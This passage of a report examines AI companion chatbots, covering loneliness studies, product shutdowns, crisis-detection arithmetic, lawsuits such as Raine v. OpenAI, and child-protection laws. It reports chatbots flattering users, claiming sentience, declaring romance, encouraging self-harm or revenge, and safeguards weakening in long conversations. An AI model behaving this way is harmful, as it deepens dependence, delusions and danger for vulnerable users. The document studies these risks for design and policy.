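People who chose to use the chatbot more ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. Critics of companions usually cite this result, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so the trial is no better than a survey at showing whether heavy use caused these outcomes.

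### A year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*), 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, and 26–30% were using chatbots socially in each survey. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

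Folk and Dunn found the second link only when they measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, lonelier people still turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not predict further loss of connection. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* suggests that the more deeply rooted parts of loneliness are harder to change in either direction. The single-question result may also be a fluke, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

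Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to continue, and those who used them intensively at the second survey had lower wellbeing. The estimated effect is small. Someone whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average at the start would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing a year later through continued use. The figure is 0.02 for using chatbots as company and for confiding in them.

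In Zhang and colleagues' data, less time with other people accounts for only a little over a quarter of the association between more intensive use and lower wellbeing, but they conclude that it is the main explanation. More intensive use went with less time with people (−0.17), and more time with people went with higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of about −0.02. The link that remains after allowing for time with people is larger, at −0.06, though it is not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

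### Why short and long studies differ

People who choose a companion differ from those who don't, and Folk and Dunn's results suggest that loneliness is one reason they choose it. A survey can therefore find lonely users even if the chatbot does them no harm. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for wellbeing at the start, but they measured time with people only at the second survey. They therefore can't distinguish someone who lost her friends in a divorce and then turned to Character.AI from someone whose friends drifted away because she was always chatting with it.

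Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Only 37% of Zhang and colleagues' participants returned, mostly because the others had left the platform used to recruit them. The heaviest users and people with high wellbeing were less likely to return. The study could overstate or understate the harm, depending on whether the missing heavy users were mostly content or in trouble. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but they acknowledge that it can't remove bias from factors they didn't observe.

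The short-term and long-term findings can also both be true. Suppose a woman talks to a companion for 40 minutes every evening and feels better each time, but over the year she stops phoning her sister. An experiment that measured her mood before and after each chat would record hundreds of improvements but would not detect that the calls had stopped.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that AI use can displace people in this way. The researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks, and blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Two weeks after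 the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

However, 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so they may have reacted very differently from people who lose a confidant. They also knew they were giving up AI, which may have affected their answers. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

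On balance, companions relieve loneliness for a while, and light use seems to do little lasting harm or good. Heavy use may make some people lonelier, but the average effects are small and their cause is uncertain.

Averages can hide people who are badly affected. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles early dependence. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 given a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, or for every 11 when people also discuss emotional subjects. These people were not clinically addicted, but one in 23 would mean about 430,000 extra people among 10 million users. People with few friends may be more at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026)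 reports lower wellbeing among users with small social networks who look to companions for emotional support.

A company could easily miss this by asking users whether they feel cared for. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. Users in the closer groups felt much more connected and cared for, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness.

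### Remedies, tested and untested

Changing the chatbot's behaviour has the most evidence behind it. The trials by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues both favour a chatbot that flatters users less or seeks less of a relationship with them. Kirk and colleagues also found that people's liking for the more distant versions grew over the weeks. Designers can therefore cut automatic agreement and declarations of attachment with little risk of hurting users, as long as they don't make the chatbot cold.

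The evidence for breaks is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested a two-week break, enforced by software, that participants had agreed to take for $40 a week. China requires a far milder measure, a pop-up after two hours, and there seems to be no comparable trial of pop-ups on companion chatbots. Operators that use pop-ups should show them at a pause in the conversation and make stopping as easy as continuing.

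Time limits for adults are also largely untested. Limits that users set themselves are the easiest to defend, because they enforce the user's own decision. One sensible design lets people tighten a limit at once but makes them wait until the next day to loosen it, so that a limit set in the morning lasts all day. The arguments for hard caps on children's sessions are different.

A chatbot should encourage users to connect with other people, preferably by picking up something they have said. If a man mentions a sister, the chatbot can offer to help him write to her. Telling a friendless man to reach out to his friends will only remind him that he has none. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest letting companions join conversations among partners, relatives or friends to support those relationships. Some families would surely hate this, and nobody has yet shown that it makes users less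 lonely.

The last remedy is a check-in when a user shows warning signs. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, looked for six signs of behavioural addiction in posts from seven Reddit communities:

- the companion dominates the person's thoughts
- the person uses it to manage moods
- use and attachment escalate
- the person becomes anxious without it
- relationships or goals outside the app suffer
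- attempts to quit fail

They inferred these signs from what people wrote, without diagnosing anyone. Most of the signs are not enough on their own to justify checking on a user. Using a companion to manage moods, for example, is not necessarily a problem, since people also use music that way. Failed attempts to quit and harm to other parts of a user's life are better reasons to check. Such harm came up more often with companions in the role of coach or guardian than with romantic partners, so an operator that checks only on users with romantic companions would miss many of the people affected.

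A check-in might say, "You've told me twice this month that you want to chat less. Would you like to set a limit, or leave things as they are?" This uses the person's own words and leaves the choice to them. An operator could test the check-in by sending it to a randomly chosen group of eligible users and not to the rest, then asking both groups two months later about their friendships and whether they had kept to their plans.

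### The adult who talks only to the chatbot

XiaoIce's makers were willing to override a user only to prevent harm, and they had in mind someone who talks to nobody but XiaoIce. Suppose a 34-year-old woman has a job, talks to XiaoIce for five hours a day and to nobody else outside work, and says she is happy. Restricting her for her own good would be paternalism, and the makers' rule would allow it only if isolation counts as harming oneself.

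One argument for restricting her is that the company can hardly claim to be leaving her alone now, since it chose an endlessly sympathetic personality and tuned the system to produce longer conversations. She may also be one of those who want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. Friends and relatives are affected too, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they lose company when someone gives their time to a chatbot.

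There are also reasons not to shut out a user who seems isolated. Many adults live with little company, by choice or otherwise, and no one would take novels away from a man who reads alone every night. The developer sees only the user's chats, so it may not know that she is housebound, caring for a parent, or hiding from a violent partner. Shutting her out would remove the companionship she has without replacing it, and she could install a less careful app within minutes. Average effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation are also a poor reason to override one person's choice.

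The company would also make many mistakes in identifying people like her. Suppose 1% of 10 million users are isolating themselves harmfully, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag 80,000 people correctly and 495,000 wrongly, so only about 14% of those flagged would have the problem. Locking them all out would punish about six people wrongly for every one it might help. Asking them all a polite question would do little harm to those wrongly flagged, although even this requires software to search private conversations for signs of loneliness.

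John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought we may seize him if the bridge is certain to fall and there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river. If it only might fall, we should warn him and let him decide. The XiaoIce user's case is much closer to the second situation, because the harm is uncertain and slow, and there is plenty of time to talk to her.

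Designers therefore shouldn't lock out a competent adult just because she talks to nobody else. But they need no permission to stop optimising for the time she spends, turn off messages that prompt her to return, or make the chatbot less flattering, because these are decisions about their own product. They can also show her how her hours of use have changed over the year and ask whether she is happy with that. They can offer her a limit, or a short wait before a sixth hour, with the option to switch the wait off. XiaoIce's 30-minute timeout was a similarly mild restriction.

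Some dependent people will decline every offer, and this approach will fail them. The case for enforcing a limit is stronger if a user says that she wants to stop and can't, because the limit then helps her do what she wants. It is also stronger if she is in immediate danger, but even then a lockout alone could make things worse, and she needs a person to help her.

### When the company changes or ends the companion

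Designers can also harm attached users by taking a companion away. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company altered, restricted or closed a companion that people were using. Half of these changes served safety or legal compliance. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

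The researchers then analysed about 7 million posts and comments from Reddit communities around 19 of these events, with three unaffected communities as controls for wider trends. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds of suicidal language by about 11.5%. The absolute change is small. If 2% of posts had expressed anxiety before an event, about 2.2% would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. A classifier may also misread grief over a companion that "died" as suicidal thoughts.

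When a change removed or restricted something the relationship relied on, the odds of suicidal language rose 46% more than when it did not. The odds of language expressing loneliness rose 49% more when the company offered no practical help than when it did. These comparisons rest on very few events. The figures probably also overstate the effect of an ordinary update, because Do and colleagues mostly selected changes already known to have upset people.

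The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead and offered no practical help. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 of its users, many of whom described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another service. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. Users kept their companions, but many felt the companion's identity had changed, and mourned it. De Freitas reports that Replika users expect to mourn their companion more than any other technology researchers asked about, and that they expect to mourn only a pet more.

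These cases put designers in an awkward position, because the remedies for dependence are themselves changes to a companion. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering overnight may do the right thing and still cause distress. A careful change or closure would go roughly like this:

1. Work out what users will lose. A new model may look like a routine upgrade to engineers and like a different person to someone who has talked to the old one every night.
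2. Announce what will change, when and why. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before the end of an AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, especially among the most attached. The best length of notice is unknown. A week is too short to move years of conversations, and two or three months seems reasonable for a closure.
3. Let users export their conversations, memories and the description of the companion's character in a form they can read and reuse. Inflection offered users of its chatbot Pi a way to export their conversations. An export will not fully recreate the companion, because another model will behave differently, and the company should admit this.
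4. Run the old and new versions side by side for a time, and let people switch between them. If the old version is dangerous, the company should withdraw it at once and put the effort into explanation and support.
5. Offer a goodbye, but don't impose one. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, although it took extra time. The chatbot must not say that it is afraid or beg the user to save it.
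6. Provide staff who can answer questions, along with details of human support, and watch for distress over the following weeks.

All this costs money, which a failing company doesn't have. If keeping the servers running costs $1 per user per month, three months' notice for 100,000 users costs $300,000. Operators should set that sum aside while they are solvent, where creditors can't reach it.

### Robots that depend on a company's servers

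A robot can outlast the online service it needs to work. Embodied, which made Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, shut down after a funding round collapsed. Moxie relied on the company's cloud service, so even an undamaged robot could stop talking. Embodied gave families advance notice and introduced OpenMoxie, a community project to preserve the robot's basic functions. Do and colleagues report that researchers who studied the shutdown still found that it placed a heavy emotional and technical burden on families.

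Designers can prevent much of this before the robot goes on sale. They can build in a basic offline mode in which the robot still moves, plays stored stories and explains in plain words that its online service has ended. They can also deposit the software, and the keys needed to run it, with a third party that releases them if the company fails. The box should state how long the company guarantees the online service, because a buyer may reasonably decide against a companion that could stop talking in two years.

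## Recognising and helping a user in crisis

Designers can limit users' dependence over months, but a user who is thinking of killing herself tonight needs a good answer to her next message. A crisis protocol has to cover suicide, self-harm, delusions, eating disorders and violence, and an agreeable chatbot can make each of these worse in a different way.

The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion is a belief that does not change when evidence contradicts it. A chatbot that agrees with everything a user says seems to supply evidence for the delusion. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for diet advice that is harmless to most people but dangerous to them. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had given them weight-loss tips.

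When a user is at risk of harming others, the person in danger may never have used the chatbot. Fortune (2025) reports a lawsuit by the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. They allege that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. In a related federal case, the judge observed that the risks a company knows about may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. A protocol written only for suicide would therefore miss some risks to other people.

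### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls theirs the first suit of its kind against the company. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the complaint, he first used ChatGPT for homework, then began confiding in it, and eventually asked it for help in ending his life. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide and systematically isolated him from the people who loved him. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

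These claims come from opposing parties in a case that is still pending. Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 suits against OpenAI, including Raine, be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general had also filed their own suits in October. Bernard and Hendrix describe these as centring on unfounded claims of safety (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

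Designers can learn from the case however the court rules. If ChatGPT did suggest help more than 100 times, it repeatedly detected the danger but kept giving a response that wasn't working.

### Chat logs of delusional conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 28 labels, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a language model apply them. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a sample of 560 judgments.

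The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%. About half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light.

Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 about violence towards others. The chatbot acknowledged the user's pain after 66% of the suicidal messages, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56%, and encouraged or helped with self-harm after 10%. It discouraged violence after only 17% of the violent messages. The paper's introduction gives the rate at which it encouraged violent thoughts as a third, but a later passage gives 17%, perhaps through confusion with the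 rate at which it discouraged violence. One man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge.

The study can't show how common such conversations are, or how often a chatbot causes a delusion, because the researchers recruited people for whom something had already gone wrong. Some of them might have become deluded anyway. As early as 1919, psychiatrists described patients who believed that a machine controlled them. But those machines didn't reply, and a chatbot that replies with agreement removes one of the ordinary checks on a strange idea. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

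### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people showed signs of crisis in a given week that autumn. The last column applies the same shares to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
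| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

The groups overlap. To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had clinicians review the guides, and used an automated system to search real conversations for matches. OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers greatly.

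A little algebra shows how much. A detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. The measured share of users includes false alarms, so the true share is:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for its detector. If the detector's sensitivity was 90% and its specificity was 99.99%, a measured 0.15% means that about 0.16% of users were at risk. If its specificity was only 99.9%, the true share was about 0.06%, and most of the people flagged were not at risk. The measured 0.15% could also be too low, because some people hide their plans or use words that the detector doesn't recognise.

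### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot each week and that 0.15% of them, or 150,000, are at risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity finds 135,000 of them and misses 15,000. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,850,000 users, or 998,500 people, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. If the designers raise the specificity to 99.9% without reducing sensitivity, the false alarms fall to 99,850 and about 57% of flags are correct.

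In practice the two usually trade off. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations. (The missed users won't be a random sample either, if the detector works less well for some dialects.)

False alarms also accumulate. If a detector with 99% specificity checked users weekly and its errors were independent from week to week, 41% of users who were never at risk would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 0.41). With 99.9% specificity, 5% would be. In practice, the detector would repeatedly flag the same people, such as those who write crime fiction, so it would affect fewer people but flag some of them constantly.

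What the system may do with a flag depends on how much harm it does when the flag is wrong.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When 12% of flags are right | When 57% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask gently how the person is; refuse dangerous information | A puzzling question or a needless refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Offer a crisis line and continue the chat | Mild annoyance | Yes | Yes |
| Have trained staff read the conversation | Loss of privacy | No | Only for severe or repeated signs |
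| Alert a contact whom the user has chosen | A secret revealed, perhaps to the wrong person | No | Only after staff review |
| Call emergency services | Police at the door | No | Only if staff judge that someone's life is in immediate danger |

Staff review is expensive as well as intrusive. If each flag took five minutes to review and each reviewer read for 30 hours a week, the less specific detector would need about 3,150 reviewers and the better one about 650. The reviewers for the less specific detector would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people who were in no danger.

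A second automated check could reduce the number of false flags. Suppose it examines everyone flagged by the better detector, keeps the flag for 90% of those at risk and removes it for 95% of the rest. About 121,500 correct flags and 5,000 false ones would remain, so 96% would be correct. Both models may misread the same dark joke, however, and then the second check would remove fewer false flags than this. The two checks together would also miss 28,500 people at risk, nearly twice as many as the first alone. People whose flag is removed should therefore still get the gentle question and the crisis line.

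Even a correct flag shows only that someone has expressed suicidal intent, and many such people are in no immediate danger. This is another reason not to send the police automatically, however accurate the detector becomes.

### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, yet give an answer that breaks its safeguards after many more messages. A likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on everything said so far. After hundreds of affectionate or fictional messages, the most natural next reply may be another of the same kind.

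The logs that Moore and colleagues collected fit this account. Chatbots declared romantic interest and claimed sentience much more often in longer conversations. But the chatbots' flirting may have kept people talking, since a romantic message predicted that the conversation would continue for more than twice as long.

Huang and colleagues found that models broke the Social AI Design Code more often in conversations of two to five turns than in their opening replies. They had selected conversations in which ChatGPT broke the code only after its first reply, which may explain some of the increase. Five turns is also much shorter than a conversation that lasts all night.

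A long conversation is riskier even if the safeguards never weaken. A model that handles each dangerous message correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a mistake, if its errors are independent.

On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had picked as likely to cause failures. The company ran these tests itself, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that such tests deliberately use hard cases, so their error rates don't describe ordinary use. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that evaluations need long conversations that reflect how vulnerable people use chatbots, which general collections of chat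 logs don't capture.

There is good evidence that safeguards can weaken, though nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much they weaken today. Designers can protect against this by using a separate model to check the conversation for signs of danger. That model should not take part in the conversation or play a character.

### A crisis protocol

Suppose a man has told his companion chatbot over three weeks that he lost his job, that he can't sleep, and that his family would manage better without him. Tonight he asks for help with some goodbye letters. He has never used the word "suicide". A protocol for someone like him could go like this:

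1. Detect signs across the whole conversation. Suppose each of three signs is ten times as common among people at risk as among others. Starting from 0.15%, the first sign raises the probability that he is at risk to 1.5%, the second to 13% and the third to 60%. This assumes that the signs are independent, and they rarely are, since losing a job also costs people sleep. Still, a system that reads one message at a time would never get past 1.5%. It should carry a short record of warning signs over to new chats, and delete the record after a set period.
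2. Respond without abandoning him. The chatbot should leave any role-play and ask plainly: "That sounds like a lot to carry alone. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Moore and colleagues note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help people. The chatbot must refuse anything that would help him act on them, but it shouldn't end the conversation, because a refusal followed by silence leaves him by himself.
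3. Offer help that exists where he lives. The American crisis line, 988, is no use to someone in Lebanon, where one of the families suing OpenAI lives. The operator needs a list of services for each country, with their languages and opening hours, and someone has to check regularly that the numbers work. The chatbot can also offer to help him write to his sister instead.
4. Escalate repeated signs. If he says the same thing the next night, the chatbot should ask whether he called and what happened. A man who waited 40 minutes for an answer needs a different suggestion. The operator could put him through to a counsellor by text or phone, and should switch off romantic role-play and any messages that invite him back.
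5. Decide when to tell another person. A trained member of staff should read the relevant messages before the company contacts anyone.

Companies can also move such a conversation to a model that may handle it more safely. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. Huang and colleagues found that extended reasoning did not make models follow their design code better. That code covers flattery and attachment rather than crises, so both claims may be right, but an operator should test whether switching models helps before relying on it.

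The chatbot should adapt the second step to other dangers. If a user has a delusion, it should take the fear seriously without endorsing the belief. In an example from OpenAI, a user thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model tells him no aircraft can do that, acknowledges that he is frightened, takes him through a calming exercise and suggests talking to a doctor or a friend. The content is good, but the reply is far too long for someone in a panic. If a user with an eating disorder asks for a diet plan, the chatbot should withhold it and explain why. If a user threatens violence, it should discourage the act and ask what would keep everyone safe tonight.

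### What the laws require

All twelve American companion chatbot laws require a crisis protocol, usually as a condition of offering the product, according to Tobey and colleagues. The operator must detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the person to crisis services. Several states also cover other dangers, such as severe emotional crises, violence towards others and eating disorders. An operator can meet the common minimum while ignoring a user's delusions or repeatedly sending the same hotline number.

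Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further and require a procedure for escalating repeated or severe signs. In Oregon, the operator must design it so that if someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the chatbot provides "additional intervention" based on "clinical best practices and expertise". Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, which concerns detection more than the chatbot's response.

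Oregon's reference to best practice is less exact than it sounds. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so best practice can't settle what every reply should say. It can still establish that clinicians should be involved. An operator in Oregon should be able to name the clinicians who designed the additional step, give the evidence they relied on, and show what happened to users who reached it.

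China's measures also require providers to intervene in a crisis and contact someone. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Zhang Jiyu, who suggests supportive replies for general risks and alerts to designated contacts in more serious cases. This grading suits the arithmetic well, provided a person checks each case before it counts as serious.

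### When to tell someone else

The argument for telling someone is simple: a death can't be undone, and a friend in the next room can do things that no chatbot can. The Lebanese family's suit complains that ChatGPT did not alert emergency services when their son talked about killing himself. Any parent would understand that complaint. (Alerts to parents are a separate matter, because children have less privacy to lose.)

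However, people often tell a chatbot what they haven't told anyone else, and some will stop if it might report them. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such systems send people to professional help immediately, but it also notes concern about involuntary interventions in the research it reviewed. If automatic alerts led a fifth of the 150,000 people at risk to keep quiet, the chatbot would lose 30,000 chances to help, twice as many as the detector misses. Nobody knows the real fraction, but an operator could estimate it by asking users what they would confide under different policies.

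An alert can also reach the wrong person. A woman's emergency contact may be the partner she is afraid of. Police who arrive without warning may frighten or hurt someone who is psychotic.

The best arrangement is to let adults name a trusted contact while they are well and change that contact whenever they like. In a crisis, the chatbot should first ask whether it may contact that person. Without consent, the operator should act only if a trained staff member believes someone is in immediate danger of dying.

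Threats against other people justify a lower bar for contacting the police than self-harm does, because the potential victim has not agreed to the risk. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to others but was not referring cases of self-harm to them, out of respect for users' privacy. Not referring is defensible in most cases of self-harm, but an absolute rule would forbid calling for help even when a user says she has already taken an overdose.

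Whatever the operator's policy on contacting others about a user in crisis, users should know it before they confide anything. One sentence on the first screen would be enough, such as "We will contact someone about you without asking you first only if a trained person has read your messages and believes a life is in immediate danger."

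## Protecting children and teenagers

Designers should mostly respect an adult's choice to use a chatbot as a romantic companion, decline a time limit or decide whom the chatbot may contact in a crisis, because an adult can understand what she is agreeing to. A nine-year-old often can't, and a 15-year-old can only partly. Teenagers are also still learning how friendship and romance work, so a companion that always agrees with them may shape what they expect of other people before they have much experience of relationships.

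### What is known about teenagers

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily, but only 12% had turned to one for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) that 72% of the teenagers it surveyed had tried an AI companion and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Because that 72% is higher than Pew's figure for using any chatbot, many teenagers in the Common Sense survey probably understood "companion" loosely.

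There is less research on overreliance. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots* (Namvarpour et al., 2025) analysed 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit community by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many said they had started using chatbots for support or creative play, then experienced conflict with the rest of their lives, withdrawal and relapse. They reported losing sleep, doing worse at school and drifting away from people.

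All of this evidence is self-reported. Nobody checked the posters' ages or school marks, and teenagers who are content with a chatbot have little reason to write about quitting it. The posts show what overreliance can look like but not how common it is. The best experiments, by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, don't fill this gap because they recruited only adults. The case for protecting teenagers therefore rests on a few deaths, on what teenagers say about themselves, and on the reasonable guess that they are at least as susceptible as adults. That is enough to justify caution, especially where it has few downsides.

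### Excluding minors, restricting them, or protecting everyone

An operator can keep minors out, give them a restricted version, or give that version to every user. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, but let them keep using its general assistant.

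OpenAI chose to offer teenagers a restricted version of ChatGPT. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that let parents set quiet hours and switch off memory or voice. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its staff see signs of acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their accounts and behaviour, and when it is unsure of someone's age, it gives them the teenage version.

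Excluding minors makes most sense for a product built solely for romance. Excluding them from a general assistant would also take away help with homework. Exclusion can also hurt existing users. A 15-year-old who has confided in a character for a year and then loses access needs the same notice and support as any other user whose companion shuts down.

Giving everyone the version with child protections avoids age checks, but it treats adults as children, which matters more for some features than others. Designers should stop chatbots from pleading with any user who says goodbye, because adults lose nothing of value when the pleading is gone. Some adults do want romantic role-play and long sessions, so those features are worth an age check.

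### Age assurance and its costs

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a child. The methods differ in how much they reveal and how easily a teenager can defeat them:

- **Self-declaration.** The user types a birth date. This costs nothing and stops almost nobody who wants to lie.
- **A signal from the device or app store.** The phone tells the app which age bracket its owner belongs to. The app learns very little, but the signal is only as good as the birth date that somebody entered when setting up the phone.
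- **Behavioural estimation.** Software infers age from what people write and when they are active. Users don't have to do anything, but the operator has to analyse their private conversations.
- **Facial estimation.** Software guesses age from a selfie. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in 2024 that the average error on one set of photographs had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 in a decade. That is still too large to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.
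- **Identity documents.** These are the most accurate, but they exclude people without documents and link a name to everything the user confides.

Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained the identity photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

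Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age estimator identifies 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It misses 100,000 minors and restricts 450,000 adults, so a third of the 1.35 million people in the restricted version are adults. If two-thirds of those adults appeal, the operator has to check 300,000 selfies or documents, and the 150,000 adults who don't appeal stay restricted.

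Giving everyone the protected version would reach the 100,000 missed children but would also restrict another 8.55 million adults, or about 86 for each extra child. That trade-off is worthwhile for a ban on guilt-tripping but not for a one-hour limit. The operator could instead make the estimator more cautious, which would catch more children but misjudge more adults. Some children would still get the adult version, so it has to be tolerably safe for them.

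### California's SB 1119

California's SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", became law in September 2026, and its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine users' ages, starting with the signal from the device or app store, or give all users the protections meant for children.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and discrimination. The operator must describe how it tested for each harm, which benchmarks it used, and which experts it consulted. It must then reduce the risks it found and document how it did so.

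Only a parent can change these default settings:

- The chatbot doesn't use past conversations in new ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. This is sensible because few parents use such controls. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 of them (2%) had linked their accounts to a parent's. An operator that chooses to protect everyone must also keep the defaults for adults until it knows they are adults, which makes that option less attractive.

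The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, and from expressing romantic interest in a child. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering the child excessively, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot may not discourage the child from taking breaks, ask for purchases to keep the relationship going, or suggest that the child hide its use from parents.

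If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if that risks serious harm to the child, and if it does notify the parent, it must tell the child. This is a better rule than automatic alerts, since some children are in danger because of their parents.

Larger operators need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years afterwards. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including the makers of many specialised companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and children who suffer actual harm can sue.

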